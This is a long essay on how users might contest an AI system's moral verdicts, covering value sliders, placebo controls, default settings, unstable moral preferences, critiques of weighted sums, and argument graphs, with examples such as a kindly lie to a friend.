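It would help if users wrote down their own verdict and a reason before seeing the system's, as people in the third apartment experiment gave their own prices first. A user whose view has changed could then look for the fact or argument that changed it. If they can't find one, they have some reason to revisit their earlier judgment.

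### What counts as an error without an agreed answer

The table of right and wrong advice is only usable if someone can determine which advice was right. Advice about apartments can be checked against sale prices, and the car researchers relied on experts. Nobody has comparable authority to judge the lie, but people can still identify some errors in a moral verdict.

A verdict can rest on false or missing facts, such as the friend's serious illness. Users have an advantage here because they know the friend, but the apartment experiments suggest they could lose some of it if they concentrate on the arithmetic. A user might check that 0.9 times -0.8 is -0.72 and never notice that the illness is missing. The display could first show the question "What matters here that isn't on this list?" This would work somewhat like the warning about bathrooms, except that the system wouldn't need to have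 the missing information.

A verdict can also be inconsistent with the system's verdicts on similar cases, as in Mayne and colleagues' car dilemma with the genders swapped. People can object to such an inconsistency without agreeing on a moral theory, but they are unlikely to discover it from a display of one verdict, because they need to see both cases. They may also disagree about which cases are alike, for example whether a lie to a colleague is relevantly different from a lie to a friend. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a system could undervalue honesty in every case.

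Finally, a verdict can depart from the user's considered view, meaning what they would think with the facts, enough time and the best arguments on each side. This is hard to measure, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to doing so with everyday dilemmas. The study measured 121 people's values with a 21-item questionnaire and used the scores to infer which option each person's values favored. Participants then compared three AI advisors. The first recommended the favored option and based its reasons on the person's own priority. The second recommended the same option but based its reasons on the competing value. The third used the person's own priority to argue for the opposite option.

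In one dilemma, the user must choose between attending a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The researchers took the party to be the favored option for someone who ranks caring for others above achievement. But one advisor argued that caring for the friend also means not overextending oneself, so the user should stay home.

When people chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, 40 percent of choices went to the one that shared their priority but recommended the opposite option. The advisor that matched them on both got 31 percent, and the one that matched only their decision got 29 percent. People may like a challenge that starts from values they share. But the researchers inferred each participant's favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants may already have preferred the option that the most popular advisor recommended.

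The preference also weakened when people chose advisors for new tasks. People chose none of the advisors 38 percent of the time when the advisor would act for them, compared with 12 percent when they would only consult it. The study measured which advisor people chose, not whether they could spot bad advice. Still, it shows why a mismatch with someone's value scores is weak evidence of an error. The same value can support either option, so a system can have the user's priorities right and still reach a verdict the user would reject on reflection, or have them wrong and reach one the user would accept.

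If a user's considered view is the standard, someone who has thought about lying and is comfortable with it would count every verdict against a lie as an error, and the friend being lied to would have no say. This standard may be acceptable when someone is deciding whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, since they bear most of the consequences. It is much less convincing when the verdict concerns what they may do to somebody else.

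## What people do when they are given sliders

People in the apartment experiments could see the model's weights but couldn't change them. Setting a weight with a slider might make people think harder about it than just reading it would. Most of the evidence on this comes from social media feeds, news recommendations and forecasts of test scores, which are all quite different from moral verdicts. Two studies deal directly with people's moral views, but their participants didn't adjust the weights behind a verdict.

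### Value sliders on a social media feed

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest working test. They gave people sliders for 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition, and used the settings to reorder each person's Twitter (now X) feed. The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaire measures how people rank them.

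GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The system multiplies each score by the user's weight, adds up the products and puts the posts with the highest totals first. For example, if tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security has 0.25, a post about security needs a score four times as high to rank equally with a post about tradition.

The feed uses nearly the same weighted sum as the verdict on the lie, but its weights express what someone wants to read, which nobody has to defend. They run from -1 to +1, and setting achievement to -1 is a sensible way to see less boasting. In a moral verdict, a weight of -1 on honesty would count a lie's dishonesty in its favor.

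In the first experiment, 141 people filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers reordered each person's feed by one of that person's top values at a time. Participants then saw the reordered feed and Twitter's own side by side, unlabeled, and said which had more content reflecting the value. They were right in 76.1 percent of trials, while guessing would have given 50 percent. They were right 89.7 percent of the time for caring, but only 47.1 percent of the time for avoiding upsetting others, which is no better than chance.

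In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders and could watch the feed change, but most people could move only a set number of them, from one to five. They then tried to pick out the feed built from their own settings. People who had changed one slider succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.5 percent for people who had changed more than one. Assuming people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize their feed, they recognized it about 45 percent of the time after changing one slider and 23 percent after changing more than one.

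Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had planned to test whether recognition falls steadily as people change more sliders, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). An exploratory comparison between one slider and several gave p = 0.02, but the researchers made it after noticing the drop, and comparisons chosen this way are more likely to produce low p-values by chance. The drop is still plausible, because several values pull the posts in different directions.

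People who could move more sliders did not report significantly more effort, but with only about 40 people per group, the test could have missed a modest difference. Some participants with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others complained about the limit. If the drop in recognition is real, people may lose track of what their settings do without feeling that the task takes more effort.

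A slider also has no effect when there is nothing for it to weight. If a person's feed has no posts about achievement, raising the weight on achievement changes nothing. Likewise, a loyalty slider would not change the verdict about the lie if the system had never put loyalty on the list.

### Why recognizing the effect isn't enough

A single verdict is easier to read than 20 posts, so people would probably recognize the effect of their settings much more often than they did with feeds. If a user lowers the weight on honesty and the verdict on the lie reverses, the change is obvious. But even users who always recognized the effect would learn only that the slider did what they asked. That wouldn't give them a reason to think the original weight was a mistake, or oblige anyone to reconsider it.

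The feed experiments also had no wrong answers for people to catch. Participants compared a feed with their own settings, so someone who had set the sliders carelessly could pass as easily as someone who had thought hard about them. GPT-4o could misread a fair number of posts and still produce a recognizable feed if it read enough of the others correctly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues treat recognition as a necessary condition for a feed that reflects people's values, but acknowledge that it doesn't capture every kind of alignment. Recognition also matters for contesting a verdict, because a person who can't tell whether a slider works may waste effort on one that doesn't.

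### Sliders that don't do what they say

A placebo control doesn't have its labeled effect, but users believe it works. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied such controls on social media with interviews and an online experiment. Its slider was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were, but the placebo version put them in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked.

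When the feed surprised people, they often took responsibility for the mismatch, whether the control was real or random. Someone who turns honesty down and still gets a stern verdict might similarly assume that they chose the wrong setting, and would then have no reason to complain about the system.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 762 American adults in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working popularity slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The 2018 placebo had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. This time, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

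The average effect was small partly because most people ignored the sliders. Only 28 percent of those given the placebo slider and 32 percent of those given the working one used it. People who used either slider were probably slightly more satisfied. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8 to 12 percent.

Hsu and colleagues think that people liked the feed more because they expected the slider to improve it. They found little support for three other explanations: that clicking is satisfying in itself, that people enjoy having a control they don't use, and that a random order is more interesting. But the evidence for expectations is indirect. The researchers didn't ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to touch the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis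 didn't capture.

The effect was also small among 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. One possible reason for the larger effect in 2018 is that people then saw only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider brought up new ones. Some of the original "placebo" effect may therefore have been a real benefit.

More broadly, there is evidence that having a choice does not always make people feel in control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on choices between effectively identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted, unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that the options differed.

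This makes it less likely that people would believe a moral slider works just because they had moved it. But it doesn't apply to a slider with a false label. Nobody tells lottery players that picking a ticket improves their odds, whereas a label reading "honesty" gives users good reason to expect the slider to affect how much honesty counts.

Offering people control can even make them more critical. In an experiment from *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content* (Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues, 2026), everyone rated the same posts from a fictional platform, but half were first offered the option to filter out toxic political content. Those offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had never had the choice. Perhaps they expected a cleaner feed and were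 disappointed, or perhaps the offer made them look for hostility.

If moral sliders worked this way, someone who had turned up the weight on kindness might notice an unkind verdict sooner. But they might also be more content with the system overall, and so less inclined to report the verdict.

A developer can build a placebo slider without meaning to deceive anyone. A slider in a chat interface is a placebo if the model doesn't follow the settings it receives as text, which was a problem for many models in Mahajan and colleagues' study. If the interface shows the sum, the user can at least check that it changes as it should.

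### Who moves the sliders

People often say that they want controls. In *Designing for the better by taking users into account*, 21 Dutch news readers discussed a prototype news recommender in focus groups. They highly valued flexible settings and ways to influence the algorithm, although they sometimes doubted how much control these gave them.

People may use such settings less than they expect. In *Out of control?* (2023), Moeller, Löecherbach and colleagues had 248 people try a news recommender. Adjustable settings made people feel more in control but no more satisfied, and people seldom used them. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that the controls on real social media sites had little effect on users' satisfaction. Users often relied on workarounds instead, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

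People are probably more likely to use sliders when they care about the content. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, 60 percent or more of the people who had a slider on their own Twitter feed used it, about twice the share among people browsing a feed the researchers had put together. The comparison is rough because most of the people with their own feeds came from a different recruitment pool. Still, someone facing a real dilemma about a friend may be more willing to adjust the weights than a volunteer passing the time.

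When users leave the sliders alone, the developer's default settings determine the result. Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues (2025), in *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?*, tested the effect of a default in a trial run by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organization. People chose how much sensitive content they wanted to see, and a preset option influenced their choice. When later invited to review that choice, people whom the preset had steered away from reducing sensitive content were no more likely to switch than people who had chosen without a preset.

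The Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds?* offers the explanation that most users don't have strong preferences about getting their settings right. People might feel more strongly about a moral question. But if they don't, and a company sets every value weight to 1 by default, most of its users will leave them there. That would be poor evidence that they agree with those weights, since many would probably have kept a different default too.

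Long-term use could differ from early use, since people might ignore a slider on the first day and reach for it months later, when a verdict bothers them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues observed people for only one session, and *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (2024) argues that researchers have done too little to evaluate such interfaces in live systems.

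### A little control makes people accept more

In forecasting, a small amount of control can make people much more willing to rely on an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) addresses people's tendency to abandon a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if they make bigger ones themselves.

In one experiment, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a math test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, only 32 percent chose the model. Among people who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and among people who could overrule it on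 10 of the 20 students, 73 percent did.

People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.71 on average. In a later experiment, letting people make even small changes was enough to get more of them to choose the model, and allowing larger changes made no difference to how many did. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of the model's errors and more likely to believe that the model was better at forecasting than they were.

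In forecasting, people who could adjust the model relied on it more, and they earned more because its predictions were better than most people's own. This gain didn't depend on their adjustments improving the forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's changes often made such forecasts worse.

No test score shows that a system makes better moral judgments than its user, so greater tolerance of its errors is a drawback, because people are unlikely to contest a verdict if its mistakes don't bother them. The experiments don't show that sliders would make people more tolerant of errors in moral advice. But if even a narrow slider makes people accept a system, a company that mainly wants acceptance has little reason to offer a wide one.

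If sliders have too narrow a range, users can't change the verdict. In the example of the lie, suppose the interface lets users change each weight by at most 10 percent. A user who wants the lie approved would set the friend's well-being to 1.1 and honesty and trust to 0.9. The total would rise from -0.30 to about -0.13, so the verdict would still be against the lie even though every slider worked as labeled. With a limit of 20 percent, the most favorable settings would raise the total to about +0.05 and reverse the verdict. The display should therefore show users whether any setting within their limits can change the verdict.

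### Whether people know their own weights

All of this assumes that users have weights in mind to enter. In the feed experiment, 47 people could move all 19 sliders, and their settings correlated with their questionnaire scores, but only loosely (0.39 on average). The questionnaire measured what matters to them in life, while the sliders set what they saw on Twitter. Someone can value achievement highly and still not want to read about other people's promotions, so the loose correlation doesn't show that people misjudged themselves.

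Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, started from Genet, a model that lets users choose the moral theory an automated agent applies. Most people don't know the philosophical terms needed to make that choice, so Seakgwa built three tools to infer a person's moral theory from their answers. One used psychological questionnaires, another scenarios about values, and the third thought experiments.

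In a test with 20 people, three tools that assign each person a moral theory were all acceptably easy to use and about equally inaccurate. Seakgwa could not predict people's moral judgments from the theories the tools assigned them. Twenty people are too few to establish that the tools are equally bad, and part of the trouble may be the assumption that each person follows a single theory. Sliders avoid that assumption because a user can give weight to several values at once. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a tool by how comfortable people find it, since users might rate moral sliders as clear and pleasant but choose settings that don't match how they judge real cases.

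Even a perfect tool would be less useful if people's judgments change from day to day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they stood to gain and how many dependents they had. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered.

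When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost never changed their answers. For controversial pairs, roughly 10 to 18 percent of a person's answers, on average, differed from their usual choice. The maximum is 50 percent, for someone who picked each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies gave the same answers every time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their view.

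Close calls explain the changed answers better than carelessness does. People took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause. The researchers also fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, much like the formula for the lie, and found that people changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were close. This test is partly circular, because if someone keeps switching between two patients, the fitted weights will tend to make those patients look equal. But the reaction times support the same explanation, and it would be surprising if close calls weren't harder.

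A slider can affect the verdict most in close cases, where the user may also want a different answer a few days later.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. As a benchmark, they did the same with made-up answers that followed one fixed rule.

| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
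|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| One fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

On these figures, people agreed with themselves only about six points more often than they agreed with strangers. This small gap overstates how changeable people are, because the models for the same person each learned from a single session, while the models for different people learned from all of a person's sessions and so had far more data. With one session's data, even a perfectly consistent rule scored only about 88 percent. People fell about seven to nine points short of that score, which is the fair benchmark.

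The kidney question is a real moral choice, so the answers are better evidence about moral judgment than evidence from a Twitter feed. But participants chose between patients rather than setting weights. Their answers might be more consistent if they were asked how much honesty matters in general, or less consistent because that question is more abstract.

Software could check whether a user's weights are stable by asking for them twice, a few days apart, without showing the earlier settings. With steps of 0.25, as on the Twitter sliders, a user might set honesty to 0.5 the first time and 0.75 the second. That one-step change would move the total for the lie from +0.06 to -0.12 and reverse the verdict. The software could then tell the user that their settings don't decide the case, instead of saving the most recent ones.

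A user who moves the honesty slider from 0.5 to 0.75 may have a reason for the change. They may have remembered a friend who was furious to discover that people had been protecting her from the truth. That is a reason to give honesty more weight, and another person could examine it. The slider would show the same change if the user were only in a worse mood, which would give another person no reasoning to examine.

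## Which objections a slider can express

Many objections to a verdict are not about how much weight a consideration should get. A user who disagrees with the verdict on the lie, or with how the system reached it, could have any of several objections.

| Objection | Example | Control that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | The system assumes the friend is well, but she is seriously ill | Correct the fact and rescore the case |
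| A consideration is missing | She once asked never to hear news of this kind | Add an entry to the list |
| A consideration points the other way here | She trusts the user to be gentle about this, so trust favors the lie | Reverse the valence |
| A consideration counts too much | Honesty matters, but less than the system assumes | Change the weight |
| The reasons should not be added | Honesty counts for little because she hasn't asked | State how one reason affects another |
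| A duty can't be outweighed | Nobody may deceive a friend about her own health, so there is nothing to add up | Set a rule that overrides the sum |

A weight slider can directly express only the objection that the system gives a value too much or too little weight. People can also use it when they object to something else. For example, they might turn down honesty because the system doesn't know that a friend is ill. This will often produce the verdict they want, but the new setting will look like a disagreement about how much honesty matters, when their objection is that the system is missing a fact.

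The same happens when a consideration is missing. Suppose the list has no entry for the friend's wishes. An entry with a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of +0.7 would add 0.56 and take the total from -0.30 to +0.26. Without that entry, the user can reach the same total by raising the weight on her well-being to about 1.78. But if the software saves this weight, it will also push the verdict toward lying to another friend who has asked for a painful truth, even though the user wanted friends' wishes to matter.

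If trust favors the lie here, its valence should be +0.5 instead of -0.5, which makes the total +0.30. A slider that stops at zero can at most remove trust from the total, which leaves a tie. A slider that goes down to -1 gives the right total for this case, but saving that weight would make every later betrayal of trust count in favor of the act.

### The case against adding reasons

Someone who says that the reasons should not be added is disputing the formula, and no setting of the weights can answer that. The best-known argument for this objection comes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, starts from a common method in ethics, which he calls the contrast argument, and questions what it takes for granted. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

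1. To find out whether a factor matters morally, philosophers compare two cases that differ only in that factor. If the cases deserve different verdicts, the factor matters.
2. They then apply the result to other cases. This is legitimate only if the factor makes the same difference wherever it occurs.
3. It would do so if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor adds its own fixed amount.
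4. But some factors matter in one setting and not in another. Killing usually seems worse than letting someone die. If the person is a murderous attacker, though, it may make no difference whether the victim shoots him or fails to warn him about a cliff edge.
5. So the moral status of an act is not always a sum of this kind, and one pair of cases can't show how much a factor matters everywhere.

Kagan's argument applies only partly to the weighted formula. Kaleido rescores relevance and valence for each case, so honesty can contribute different amounts in different cases. The formula requires only that the contributions within a case add together. The argument applies more strongly to a saved slider setting, because halving the weight on honesty halves its contribution in every case, whatever else is true of the case.

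Adding values is simple, and it fits the experience of feeling reasons pull in opposite directions. But some familiar wholes have a value that differs from the sum of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than alone. The philosopher G. E. Moore called such wholes organic unities.

In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) distinguishes two explanations of such unities. In Moore's, each part keeps its own value, but the whole is worth more or less than the sum of those values. In Dancy's, a part's own value can change with the context. The two explanations require different controls. If Moore is right about the lie, honesty and well-being keep their scores and the list needs an extra entry for their combination, whereas if Dancy is right, a score already on the list has to change.

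Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. PhilPapers' *Moral particularism* summarizes his position as holding that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite side. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, gives the example that pleasure is often good, but pleasure at watching someone suffer makes things worse.

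Other philosophers accept less variation. W. D. Ross held that some considerations always create a duty, but that a more important duty can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss weak particularism, a middle position on which some considerations can count for an act in one context and against it in another, while others never change in this way. Critics of Dancy's stronger view argue that if context can change a reason in any way, it becomes unclear what makes something a reason.

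A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but each position requires different controls. On Ross's view, honesty can always count against a lie, so users never need to reverse its valence, but its importance still has to be judged case by case. On weak particularism, users need to be able to reverse some entries. On Dancy's view, they might need to reverse any of them.

### Repairs to the sum

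Defenders of the weighted sum can make three repairs, and each makes the display harder to read or to argue with.

Interaction terms add an entry for a combination of considerations, such as the surrogate model's "hurt, when asked". They can represent Moore's organic unities exactly. But eight considerations form 28 possible pairs, so an interface with a slider for each consideration and each pair would need 36 sliders. Adding every group of three would bring the total to 92. A designer could show only the pairs that matter, but would first have to identify them.

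Case-specific scoring lets the system change a consideration's direction and relevance when the facts change, as Kaleido does with consent in its three versions of a kiss. This handles much of what Dancy describes and keeps the list of considerations short. But the moral reasoning then happens inside the neural network. A user can see that trust went from -0.5 to +0.5, but not which fact caused the change or whether it should have.

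A user can imitate a duty that can't be outweighed by giving it a very large weight. Suppose a list has eight considerations, honesty contributes -0.72, and each of the other seven contributes the maximum of +1. Honesty outweighs the rest if its weight is above about 9.7. But if honesty contributes only -0.05, its weight must be above 140. With a weight that high, no kindness could justify polite praise for an ugly scarf. With a lower weight, enough small benefits could outweigh the duty in some cases.

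Treating a right as a constraint, as some philosophers do, is also different from giving it great weight. If one lie today would prevent five lies tomorrow, a concern for honesty could favor telling it, but a constraint against lying would still forbid it. When two constraints conflict and both are represented by huge weights, the software compares the numbers without showing the user that every option breaks a rule.

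A written rule applied before the weighted sum avoids most of this. "Never deceive a friend about her own health" is easier to read than a weight of 140, and people can argue about its exceptions. The weighted sum can still handle cases the rule doesn't cover.

### How people describe their own reasoning

Whether these objections matter in practice depends partly on whether ordinary people reason in ways that a sum can't represent. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee, discussed which facts about patients mattered, and chose between two patients three times while explaining their reasons. Allocating a kidney is a real moral question, but it involves choosing between patients rather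 than judging an act.

Some of the findings support weights. Participants rated how well five descriptions of decision-making matched their own. Most gave their highest ratings to if-then rules and priority weights, and many picked weights as the best match. One participant compared two patients by giving each a point per advantage, then counted dependents and years of life more heavily. But when interviewers asked about the weights, participants could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much.

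Half the participants reasoned in ways that don't fit a plain sum, using thresholds or otherwise treating a fact as more than a quantity to multiply by a weight. One said that losing a parent is enormous suffering whether one child or two go through it, so only whether a patient has dependents should count, not how many. No single weight per child can express this, because any weight that separates a patient with one child from a patient with none also separates a patient with two from a patient with one by the same amount.

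For some participants, the importance of one fact depended on another. Two said that dependents matter only when they or the patient are young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. A fourth decided by years of life and considered dependents only if the years were close, whereas in a weighted sum, enough dependents could always make up for fewer years. Some people treated fairness as a constraint, and others used the facts they found unfair only to break ties.

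The sample is small, and the interviewers used two difficult comparisons on which people had often changed their answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Some participants also confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. People may not decide in the way they say they do, and a weighted sum might still predict many of their choices. But contesting a verdict means stating a reason, so their stated reasons are still relevant evidence. Many of the reasons participants gave would need a threshold, a condition or an order of priority, which a slider does not provide.

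### Argument graphs

An argument graph gives users more to dispute than a weight. It is a network of statements in which some count for or against others. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, use graphs with the following parts:

- Each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before the software considers any other argument.
- A support link lets one argument strengthen another, and an attack link lets it weaken another.
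- Each link has an edge weight from 0 to 1, which sets how much that support or attack counts.

The software combines these into a final strength for the statement at issue, known as the topic argument. Researchers use several formulas for this. In one of the simpler ones, the software multiplies the strength of each supporter or attacker by its edge weight. With one supporter and one attacker, it subtracts the attacking product from the supporting one to get a balance, A. If B is the topic argument's base score, its final strength is:

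B + (1 − B) × A, if A is positive

B + B × A, if A is negative

Suppose the topic argument is "the lie is acceptable", with a base score of 0.5. "The truth would hurt her" supports it, with a strength of 0.8 and an edge weight of 0.5. "The lie deceives her" attacks it, with a strength of 0.9 and an edge weight of 0.8. Multiplying strength by weight gives 0.40 for the support and 0.72 for the attack, so A is -0.32 and the topic argument's final strength is 0.34.

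A user who disagrees might ask for a strength of 0.6. Yin and colleagues' method works backward from that figure to a set of edge weights:

1. It finds the range of possible results. Full support and no attack would give 0.90, and the reverse would give 0.05, so 0.6 is within reach.
2. It changes each edge weight by a tiny amount and measures the effect on the final strength. Here the strength rises by 0.40 per unit of weight on the support and falls by 0.45 per unit on the attack.
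3. It moves each weight in proportion to its effect, without letting it go below 0 or above 1. With a step size of 0.5, the support goes to 0.70 and the attack to about 0.58, which brings the strength to 0.52.
4. It measures again and repeats, with smaller steps as it gets closer, until the result is within 0.01 of the request. A second step takes the support to about 0.79 and the attack to about 0.48, for a strength of 0.60.

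The measurements in the second step are useful on their own because they show which link has the most influence. The finished settings may not express the user's objection, though. A user whose only objection is that deception counts too much could leave the support at 0.5 and lower the attack to about 0.22, which also gives 0.60. But the method also raises the weight on hurt feelings, which the user never questioned. And because it starts from the desired answer, it requires no reason for the change.

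Edge weights share some of the slider's limits. They can't fall below zero, so no setting turns an attack into a support. They also can't produce every score a user might want. Yin and colleagues give the example of a movie that scores 0.827 when a user would prefer 0.3. But the strengths they report for the arguments about acting, themes and writing imply that no edge weights can push the score much below 0.78. The score stays high mostly because of the movie's high base score, which this method doesn't change.

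The researchers tested the method on artificial graphs with random scores and links. In one experiment, on graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the method reached the requested strength every time, usually in a fraction of a second. The researchers always requested the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. This is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show whether the new weights would make sense to a person.

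### Letting users add arguments

A more promising approach lets users change the graph itself. Yin and colleagues describe a system that checks whether claims are true, from *Argumentative large language models for explainable and contestable claim verification* (Freedman and colleagues, 2025). Users can dispute its result by changing base scores or by adding arguments and links. Both controls would suit objections that edge weights can't express, although checking a factual claim is quite different from judging a lie morally, since evidence may eventually settle the claim.

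If the friend has already guessed the truth, for example, the user can lower the base score of "the truth would hurt her". If she once asked never to hear such news, the user can add her request as an argument that attacks "the lie deceives her", since she agreed in advance to some deception. If the new argument has a strength of 0.7 and its link has full weight, the strength of the deception argument falls from 0.90 to 0.27, and that of the lie rises from 0.34 to about 0.59.

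The user has changed the result without touching the original weights, and the graph now contains a reason that another person can examine. A reviewer could add an attack on the user's argument, objecting that her request was about gossip and doesn't cover this news. Because the request belongs only to this case, honesty keeps its weight in other cases.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) applies argument graphs directly to ethical dilemmas. The method puts weights on the facts of the case and deliberately gives the ethical principles no weights in advance. The software derives the strength of each attack from those facts. It then shows several possible resolutions with their weights, and the user decides how serious a violation of a principle to accept. This avoids asking anyone for a general weight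 on honesty, but someone still has to put numbers on the facts.

It is uncertain whether ordinary users could do this. Yin and colleagues leave for future work how well people can understand, trust and act on their explanations. A graph of three arguments is easy to follow, but one with eight considerations and several objections to each might be harder to read than eight sliders. Deciding which arguments attack which others also takes more thought than moving a slider. That extra effort may be worthwhile for contesting a verdict, because stating a ground mostly involves working out which argument is wrong.

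### Who notices what is missing

Even a control for adding arguments helps only if someone notices that one is missing. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, argue that designers can't be expected to list every relevant reason in advance. They illustrate this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its successor tries to work out every consequence of moving the wagon, and is still ruling out irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

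Designers of moral software face the same difficulty. A short list will leave out something that matters, and a list of everything that might matter would be useless. Kuilman and colleagues therefore want people to be able to contest a system throughout its life, so that their objections reveal what the designers overlooked. The designers then have to change the information the system takes in, the goal it pursues or the patterns it can pick up. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested with users, but it gives an objection a purpose beyond changing one person's verdict. If many users add a friend's wishes to the list, the developer has good reason to ask why the system keeps leaving them out.

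*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* gives evidence of which values language models tend to leave out. It compared the values that people and models cited when judging 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values models mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people. Inclusivity, convenience and communication were among the values the models most underused.

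The gap in variety was especially wide for dilemmas that divided the commenters. A missing consideration is most likely to matter in these dilemmas, because a close verdict is easier to change.

The study doesn't show that a typical user considers a wider range of values than a model. It had about 32 human judgments per dilemma, so much of the variety may have come from different people raising different points. The researchers used a version of Kaleido to identify the values, and any it couldn't recognize would be missing from both the human and model results. All the commenters came from one English-language forum.

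People also find it easier to notice that something is missing than to say what it is, as the unnamed missing perspectives in Sorensen and colleagues' survey suggest. Talking may help them work it out. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had dismissed patients' working hours, then realized while comparing two patients that the hours might indicate quality of life after the transplant. A system could encourage this kind of rethinking by showing users objections from people who disagree.

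A new consideration also needs a score. If the user sets it, they can make it large enough to produce any verdict. If Kaleido sets it, a consideration the user added because the model overlooked it may get a low relevance score for the same reason and hardly affect the total. A human reviewer could instead ask whether the friend's request bears on the lie.

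## Whether changing the weights for oneself counts as a challenge

A reviewer who hears about the friend's request has to decide whether it counts as a reason, whereas a user can move a slider to any setting. How much this difference matters depends on whom the verdict affects.

### Advice about one's own life and decisions about others

Suppose a user is deciding whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The system gives financial security a weight of 1 and advises staying. The user cares less about security than that and lowers the weight to 0.5, and the system then advises leaving. The user was always free to ignore the first verdict, and the default weight was only a guess about the user's priorities, which the user usually knows better than the developer does. Changing the weight may therefore be all the remedy this user needs.

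Suppose a university uses the same kind of sum to decide who gets extra time for an essay. A student whose father is in the hospital asks for a week, and the system refuses, mainly because it puts a high weight on fairness to students who met the deadline. If the university lets her experiment with a copy of the sum, she can lower that weight until her screen shows an approval, but her deadline stays the same. The experiment is useful because she can now tell the exam board which weight decided her case, but only the board can change the outcome.

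If the university instead let her settings determine the outcome, any student could approve their own extension, and the students who had met the deadline would have no say.

The lie falls between these cases, because the user needs nobody's permission but the friend has to live with the result.

### Ethics settings for self-driving cars

The debate about self-driving cars deals directly with personal settings that affect other people. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a control that sets what a car does when it can't avoid killing someone. On "altruist", the car sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. On "egoist", it does the reverse, and on "impartial", it counts everyone equally and minimizes deaths.

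Their case for the knob is largely legal. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer who made the same choice in advance, without being in danger, might not have that defense. Passengers who set the knob themselves have their own lives at stake, so the defense may protect them from punishment, although they could still have to pay damages.

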